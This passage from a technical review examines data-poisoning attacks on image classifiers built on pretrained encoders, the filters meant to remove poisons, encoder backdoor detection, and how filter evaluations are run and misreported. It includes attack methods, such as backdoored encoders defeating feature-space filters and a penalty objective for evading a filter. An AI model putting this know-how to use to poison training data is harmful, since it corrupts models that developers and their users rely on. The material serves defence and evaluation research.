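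When the encoder is frozen, removing an unusual clean example sometimes improves security. A genuine ship with the same features as a poison moves the boundary in the same way, so removing only the poison would leave part of the attack's effect. However, removing the genuine ship also makes the model worse at recognising unusual ships.

### When poisons are a minority

Even when poisons are a small share of the dataset, they may not be a minority in the part the filter examines. The five poisons in the ship and frog example are 1% of the dataset but 10% of the ships. In a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, a 1% poison budget is as large as an entire class, so an attacker who is allowed to alter existing images could alter every ship.

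Once poisons are in the majority, they determine the majority label in a neighbourhood or pull the class centroid most of the way towards themselves. Even a minority of poisons can do considerable damage. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s with 30% poisoned data. An attacker could raise the test error to 40% when the filter calculated its centroids from the poisoned data, but to at most 7% when an idealised filter used the true centroids.

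A defender can partly check this assumption if the attacker adds images, because the class becomes larger than expected. If the attacker alters existing images, the class sizes stay the same.

### Poisons that approach no particular class

Deep k-NN and characteristic vectors flag examples whose features lie near another class. This suits feature collision attacks but not Narcissus, whose poisons stay within their own class.

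Attacks that lower overall accuracy have no target image at all. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, designed one for a fixed encoder. The attacker first chooses poor weights $\hat\omega$ for the head. They then look for poison features that make training settle there, which requires the gradients of the clean and poisoned data to cancel:

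$$\nabla_\omega \mathcal L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\omega)+\nabla_\omega \mathcal L_{\text{poison}}(\hat\omega)=0 .$$

Finally, they alter real images until the encoder gives them roughly these features, a step modelled on feature collision. The images keep their original labels. The equation constrains only the combined gradient, so an individual poison does not have to approach any particular class.

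Lu and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They trained a linear head on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus 1,500 poisons. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 71.5%, or to 59.6% when they let the poisons differ more from the original images.

Some of the poisons had abnormally large pixel values, 181 in the first case and 274 in the second. Removing these raised accuracy to 85.8% and 86.4%, respectively. They made up 12% of the poisons in the first case but had caused about two-thirds of the accuracy loss. In the second case, they made up 18% and had caused about four-fifths of the loss. The remaining poisons still lowered accuracy by around seven points.

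Lu and colleagues identified the abnormal images by their pixel values, so the result does not show how a feature-space filter would perform. It does show that a simple check of pixel values is worth doing first. The attacker's main obstacle was turning features into believable images. When Lu and colleagues inserted the chosen features directly, which a real attacker normally cannot do, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

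### Wrong labels and unfamiliar data

Filters that compare an image's label with its position can tolerate many labelling errors if the errors are scattered. Suppose annotators give 30% of the images in a ten-class dataset a random wrong label. About 70% of a typical frog's neighbours still have the label "frog", and about 3% have each other label, so a majority vote among the neighbours gives the right label and the filter removes the mislabelled images. Concentrated errors are more harmful. If the annotators label 60% of the toads as frogs, most of a typical toad's neighbours have the label "frog", and the filter removes the toads with correct labels.

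All these comparisons also depend on whether the encoder's features suit the new data. An encoder trained on everyday photographs may put all chest X-rays in one small region of feature space, where an image's position depends more on exposure than on signs of disease. Neighbours then have mixed labels, the class centroids lie close together, and the filter discards many clean images. The CINIC-10 test of characteristic vectors did not cover this case.

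A developer can check this assumption before filtering by measuring how often an image's nearest neighbours share its label. If they rarely do, a head trained on the same features will probably be inaccurate too. Full fine-tuning could still produce an accurate model because it changes the features, but the filter would have used the original, unsuitable ones.

Attacks might also work better when the data differs from what the encoder was trained on. With similar limits on the images, Lu and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 21.5 points when the encoder came from ImageNet and by 6.3 points when it came from CIFAR-10 itself. They suggest the change of dataset is a large factor. However, only the ImageNet attack included oversized poisons, and without them its figure falls to 7.2 points. The two encoders also differed in size and training method, so the evidence that the change of dataset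 helps the attacker is weak.

### Encoders with a backdoor

The usual threat model for transfer learning excludes a tampered encoder, but developers often download encoders from sites where anyone can upload one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three threats. In encoder poisoning, the attacker releases a backdoored encoder or poisons the data on which somebody else trains one. In dataset poisoning, the attacker alters only the fine-tuning data. In adaptive poisoning, the attacker puts the same trigger in both the encoder and the fine-tuning data, which is possible when a developer gets them from one provider. Separate attackers can also poison the encoder and the dataset independently.

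A backdoored encoder changes the measurements that a filter relies on. A clean encoder should place a frog image that carries the trigger and is labelled "ship" near other frogs. An encoder whose backdoor responds to that trigger places the image among the ships, where its neighbours and the nearest centroid match its false label, so deep k-NN and characteristic vectors would both keep it.

If only the encoder has a backdoor, the fine-tuning data can be entirely clean, so a filter has nothing to remove. The head still learns to label the ship region of feature space "ship", and the encoder later maps any image stamped with the trigger to that region, so the model classifies it as a ship.

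Zhang and colleagues measured the adaptive threat on traffic signs, using encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, two attacks with a shared trigger succeeded 99.97% and 98.6% of the time. Two attacks that poisoned only the dataset succeeded 91.1% and 83.1% of the time. The comparison is not exact because they used different triggers.

The developer therefore needs a way to check the encoder itself. According to Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, many earlier detectors need the encoder's pretraining data, which a developer who downloads an encoder rarely has. Others use a small additional dataset but work less well when it does not resemble the pretraining data. BackdoorIDS needs only the encoder and the image under suspicion:

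1. Divide the image into 256 patches and cover them one at a time in random order.
2. Pass each version through the encoder, stopping when three-quarters of the image is covered.
3. Cluster the resulting features, using the distances among the first five versions to decide how close points in a cluster must be.
4. Flag the image if the features form more than one cluster.

The features of a clean image change gradually as more of the image is covered. If a trigger dominates the encoder's output, the features change little when other parts of the image are covered, then change abruptly once enough of the trigger is covered. Huang and colleagues report that using this difference to detect poisoned images worked better than earlier methods on several kinds of encoder, including CLIP.

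BackdoorIDS is meant for images that arrive while the model is in use. A developer could also apply it to training images, which would take about 190 encoder passes per image. This could reveal triggers that the encoder already responds to, as in adaptive poisoning. It would probably miss ordinary dataset poisoning, because a clean encoder has no special response to the trigger.

Some encoders reveal their backdoor only after a developer has fine-tuned them on clean data, as Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) show in *Poison-then-Hide*.

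## How the filters are measured

Researchers judge a filter either by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, or by checking which examples the filter removed. The two methods often give conflicting results, and studies that test the same filter in different settings sometimes reach opposite conclusions.

### Testing the trained model

Attack success rate is the most direct measure of protection, but its meaning depends on the type of attack. Each trial of a triggerless attack has one target image, so the attack either succeeds or fails. A rate of 15% over 20 trials means three of the 20 target images received the attacker's label. For a backdoor attack, researchers can test each trained model on thousands of stamped images; Han and colleagues used 9,000. In that case, a rate of 15% means the attacker can fool the model with about one stamped image in seven.

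Test accuracy measures how much a filter harms the model, but it barely drops when the filter removes clean data that the encoder has already learned from. When Han and colleagues trained only the head, accuracy was about 94.6%, which suggests that the encoder had already trained on CIFAR-10, so the head didn't need the 18% of images that EPIC removed. When they trained whole networks from scratch, EPIC removed about 40% of the images and accuracy fell from about 95% to 88%.

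### Counting what the filter removed

Every training example ends up in one of four groups. Let $TP$ be the number of poisons removed, $FN$ the poisons kept, $FP$ the clean examples removed and $TN$ the clean examples kept. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The Matthews correlation combines all four counts into one number:

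$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0 for random removal. Peri and colleagues used it to choose $k$ for Deep k-NN, because choosing $k$ by attack success alone would lead to a value so large that the filter discards much of the clean data.

The table applies these formulas to Han and colleagues' average counts for bullseye polytope at 16/255, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. Without a filter, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials.

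| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Matthews correlation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 832 | 496 | 99% | 60% | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0% |
| Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 35% | 48% | 0.4% | 0.41 | 0% |
| EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 96% | 5% | 17.7% | 0.20 | 15% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 84 | 17% | 8% | 1.8% | 0.11 | 35% |

Readers can't infer a filter's recall or precision from the last column. SAGE and Deep k-NN both stopped every attack, but Deep k-NN left 324 poisons in the data, while SAGE left about four. EPIC found nearly as many poisons as SAGE, but three attacks still succeeded, and about 19 of every 20 images it removed were clean.

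EPIC left an average of about 19 poisons per trial, or 386 across all 20 trials. The standard deviation was 69, which is possible only if one trial accounted for at least 250 of the remaining poisons. That trial may have been one of the three in which the attack succeeded, but few poisons remained in the other trials. EPIC removes examples during training, so the head may have learned from the poisons before they were removed.

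Against gradient matching at 16/255, SAGE and EPIC both left an attack success rate of 5%, but SAGE removed 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174. SAGE's recall was 96% and EPIC's was 12%.

Readers also have to check how a paper defines its terms. Han and colleagues calculate a "false-positive rate among removed examples", which is the share of removed examples that were clean, or 1 minus the precision. By that definition, SAGE's rate in the table is 40%, although it removed only 0.7% of the clean images.

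Precision depends on how common the poisons are. If they make up a share $a$ of the data, and the filter has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+(1-a)f}.$$

With SAGE's recall and false-positive rate from the table, precision would be 96% at a 14% poison budget, 60% at 1% and 13% at 0.1%, even though the filter would distinguish poisons from clean images equally well in all three cases. Precision figures from studies with different poison budgets are therefore not comparable.

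### The same filter in different studies

Published results for Deep k-NN range from complete protection to almost none. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reported one of the less favourable results in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, where they compared several filters with their own training method. For EPIC, Yang and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy, while De Gaspari and colleagues reported a large one.

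The table lists the conditions of each test. Every test used the bullseye polytope attack except Peri and colleagues', which used the older convex polytope attack. De Gaspari and colleagues' figures are for ResNet-18, and their EPIC result excludes the setting with 30% medoids.

| Study | Fine-tuning images | Poisons | Images new to the encoder? | Training of the head | Attack success after Deep k-NN | Accuracy with EPIC |
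|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | 500 | 5 | Yes | Adam | 0% | – |
| De Gaspari and colleagues | 500 | 70 | Yes | 60 passes, Adam (also SGD for EPIC) | 96% | 70–74% |
| Geiping and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | No | 40 passes | 75% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | No | 40 passes, SGD | – | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | Probably not | 40 passes, SGD | 0–20% | 95% |

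For Deep k-NN, the poisoned share of the whole dataset matters less than the number of poisons per image in the target's class. Peri and colleagues' finding of complete protection is compatible with De Gaspari and colleagues' finding of 96% attack success because this ratio was 0.1 in the first test and 1.4 in the second, high enough for the poisons to win the vote.

Geiping and colleagues found 75% attack success where Han and colleagues found none, and the ratio does not explain the difference. Both teams used a ResNet-18, 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 20 trials. The gap of fifteen successes to zero is far too large to be chance. Han and colleagues set $k$ to 5,000, the class size, while Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which may have led to a different $k$. The unfiltered models' accuracy also differed,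 at 92.0% in one study and 94.6% in the other.

The earlier doubt about Han and colleagues' retraining with gradient matching at 8/255 applies here too. With bullseye polytope at 8/255, attack success fell from 100% to 20% even though Deep k-NN removed only about 65 of the 500 poisons. With gradient matching at 16/255, on networks trained from scratch, it fell from 95% to 10% after Deep k-NN removed 39 of 500 poisons. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports 75% attack success both with Deep k-NN and with no defence.

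Training length doesn't explain this. Liu and colleagues trained for 80 passes and Han and colleagues for 200, but longer training seems to help the attacker. Yang and colleagues found that, without a filter, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes and 45% after 200. Whatever the cause, SAGE's recall doesn't depend on retraining, so it is stronger evidence for SAGE than the attack success rates are.

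Deep k-NN's recall also rose with the perturbation budget in Han and colleagues' bullseye polytope tests, from 13% at 8/255 to 35% at 16/255 and 44% at 22/255. Larger changes probably move more poisons out of their own class in feature space.

The ranking of spectral signatures and Deep k-NN reversed between two tests. In Geiping and colleagues' test, spectral signatures stopped every bullseye polytope attack and left accuracy at 92.1%. In De Gaspari and colleagues' test on the same type of network, 74% of the attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell to 65%. Geiping and colleagues note that their setting suits filters because many poisons gather near one target. A removal quota can also take several hundred images from a class of 5,000 with little harm, which is not possible with a class of 50.

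For EPIC, the size of the dataset remains the most likely cause of the difference in accuracy, but other conditions differed too. The head was probably less sure of images that were new to the encoder, and clean images with uncertain predictions are more likely to have isolated gradients. Training also lasted 50% longer in De Gaspari and colleagues' test, which gives EPIC more rounds to remove images if it runs after every pass. The share of poisoned images was 14 times as high, but this is a less likely explanation because removing poisons does not in itself reduce accuracy. Nobody appears to have varied these conditions one at a time.

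### The case for common settings

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks rather than filters. They rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one detail at a time. The feature collision attack succeeded in 92% of trials on the small network used in its original tests and in 4% of trials on a ResNet-18.

They also varied the dataset size while keeping the poison share at 1% and the rest of each attack's original setup unchanged.

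| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 500 poisons in 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 100% | 26% |
| Feature collision | 46% | 78% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 53% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 92% |

The convex polytope attack is the strongest of the four in the small dataset and the weakest in the large one.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues' benchmark fixes these details, with 25 poisons among its 2,500 fine-tuning images. It tests each attack on the same 100 randomly drawn combinations of target image, base class and images to alter. On the benchmark's website, they require anyone who submits an attack to publish the poisoned datasets, so that others can check the result without making new poisons. Filter developers could use these datasets to compare filters on identical poisons.

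These published figures need checking, because the website gives 32% for feature collision on Tiny ImageNet against an unknown encoder, while the paper gives 2%.

The benchmark pretrains its encoders on CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10, which answers Schwarzschild and colleagues' objection to earlier work. Several attack papers called their setting transfer learning even though they fine-tuned on images from the encoder's own training set. For feature collision, this means the attacker can tamper with the dataset only during the last few passes of training. A developer who already had a clean copy of the data would not need to fine-tune on a poisoned one.

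Liu and colleagues concede that such a setup "is not the true transfer learning setting" but defend it as a worst case. It isn't always the worst case even for attack strength, since the convex polytope attack's success rate rose from 88% to 100% with an encoder trained on CIFAR-100. The setup is probably easy for a filter, because the encoder has already learned to group those same images by label.

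Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked how much of a class one attacker could plausibly control. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. By that standard, poisoning 10% of a class is ambitious, and De Gaspari and colleagues' ship class, which was probably 58% poisoned, is extreme. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data.

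### Attacks that fail without a filter

Peri et al. and De Gaspari et al. tested their filters only on attacks that succeed without a filter, while Han et al. counted every attack, and either choice can make the results misleading.

Counting every attack makes a filter look good when the attack is weak. In Han and colleagues' trials, feature collision had fairly low success rates after Meta-Sift (15%, 25% and 35% at the three perturbation budgets), but the rates were the same without a filter.

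Counting only the attacks that succeed without a filter avoids this problem but can leave very few trials. At 8/255, only three of the 20 feature collision attacks succeeded without a filter, so a filter would get a perfect score by stopping those three.

Testing a filter only on attacks that succeeded without it also hides any harm the filter does, because a success rate that starts at 100% can only fall. On Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in six of 20 trials (30%) without a filter and ten of 20 (50%) after Meta-Sift. The difference could be chance, but a test limited to the six successful attacks could not have detected a rise.

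Selecting only attacks that succeeded in an earlier run without a filter also gives filters credit for attacks that would have failed on retraining without one. If each set of poisons works in 80% of training runs, a fifth of the selected attacks would fail this way. Researchers can measure this by training twice without a filter, and they can report how many attacks they tried and how many worked with and without the filter.

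### How much 20 trials can show

If an attack still succeeds with probability $p$ after filtering, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This one-sided 95% limit is 14% for 20 trials, 63% for three, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

Small differences between filters mean little with so few attacks. SAGE let through none of 20 bullseye polytope attacks at 16/255, and EPIC let through three. If the two filters were equally good, all three successes would be against the same filter about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 5% and 15% requires roughly 140 trials per filter.

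The usual standard error for an observed rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This is zero when every trial has the same outcome, which understates the uncertainty. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore substitute $\hat p=1/2$ when there are fewer than five successes or failures, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 trials.

Later papers understate the uncertainty. When all 20 trials agree, Geiping and colleagues give a worst-case error of 5.59 points, but the formula gives 11.2. Liu and colleagues repeat this figure, and their other error values match a version of the formula that takes the square root of $n$ but not of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. For example, they report an error of 4.2 points for Deep k-NN's 75%, but the correct value for 20 trials is 9.7.

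These formulas also assume independent trials. De Gaspari and colleagues seem to have used the same 30 frog photographs at three perturbation budgets. A photograph that is easy to attack at one budget is probably easy to attack at the others, so these 90 trials contain less information than 90 different targets would.

Backdoor tests have a similar problem. Testing on nine thousand stamped images gives a precise success rate for one trained model, but the rate can differ for the next, so the number of runs matters more here than the number of images. Over Han and colleagues' ten runs, the Wicked-Blended backdoor succeeded on an average of 56% of images after SPECTRE filtering, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points.

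### What a sound test would report

A sound test would begin with unpoisoned data, since a developer usually has no evidence of an attack. Recall and the Matthews correlation are undefined on such data, and precision is zero if the filter removes anything, so the test would instead report the number of images removed from each class and the accuracy of a model trained on the rest, including its accuracy on the smallest classes and subgroups.

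In the test with poisoned data, the researchers would report all four counts for every trial, not just averages. As a control, they would remove the same number of images from each class at random. They would also vary the number of poisons and state it as a share of both the dataset and the attacked class. They would choose the filter's settings in advance, without using the number of poisons, which Geiping and colleagues supplied to the filters they tested.

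The classes should also vary and include similar pairs, such as cats and dogs. Success rates changed moderately when Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the classes at random, though they call the change dramatic. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair and 92% on random pairs. The convex polytope attack succeeded in 83% and 88%, respectively. These attacks faced no filter, so the rates don't show how much a filter's performance varies with the pair.

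Larger images would make the test more realistic and possibly harder. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same limit per pixel gives the attacker more ways to change the features. The encoders should include vision transformers and self-supervised networks, and at least some should not have been trained on the classes in the fine-tuning set.

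Finally, the attacker should know the filter. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can design poisons to minimise any measure of anomaly that a filter uses. Against characteristic vectors, for example, an attacker could take the usual attack objective $A$ for $m$ poisoned ships $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and add a penalty:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\ A(x_1,\dots,x_m)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max\!\Big(0,\ d(x_j,\text{ship})-\min_{y\ne\text{ship}}d(x_j,y)\Big).$$

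Here $d$ is the filter's distance from an image to a class. The penalty is zero when every poison is at least as close to the ships as to any other class, so none meets the filter's criterion for removal. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much attack strength the attacker gives up to avoid removal. The researchers would try several values of $\lambda$, recompute the centroids with the poisons included, and report the highest attack success rate after filtering. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade EPIC by giving the poisons similar gradients, but they did not test this.

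A test against an adaptive attack also needs enough trials. Liu and colleagues tested their defence, which adds noise to the training images instead of filtering them, against a backdoor attack adapted to that noise. Attack success after the defence was 22% for the ordinary attack and 31% for the adapted one, with reported errors of 8 to 9 percentage points. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, but 24 poisoned datasets are too few to rule out a real increase of that size.
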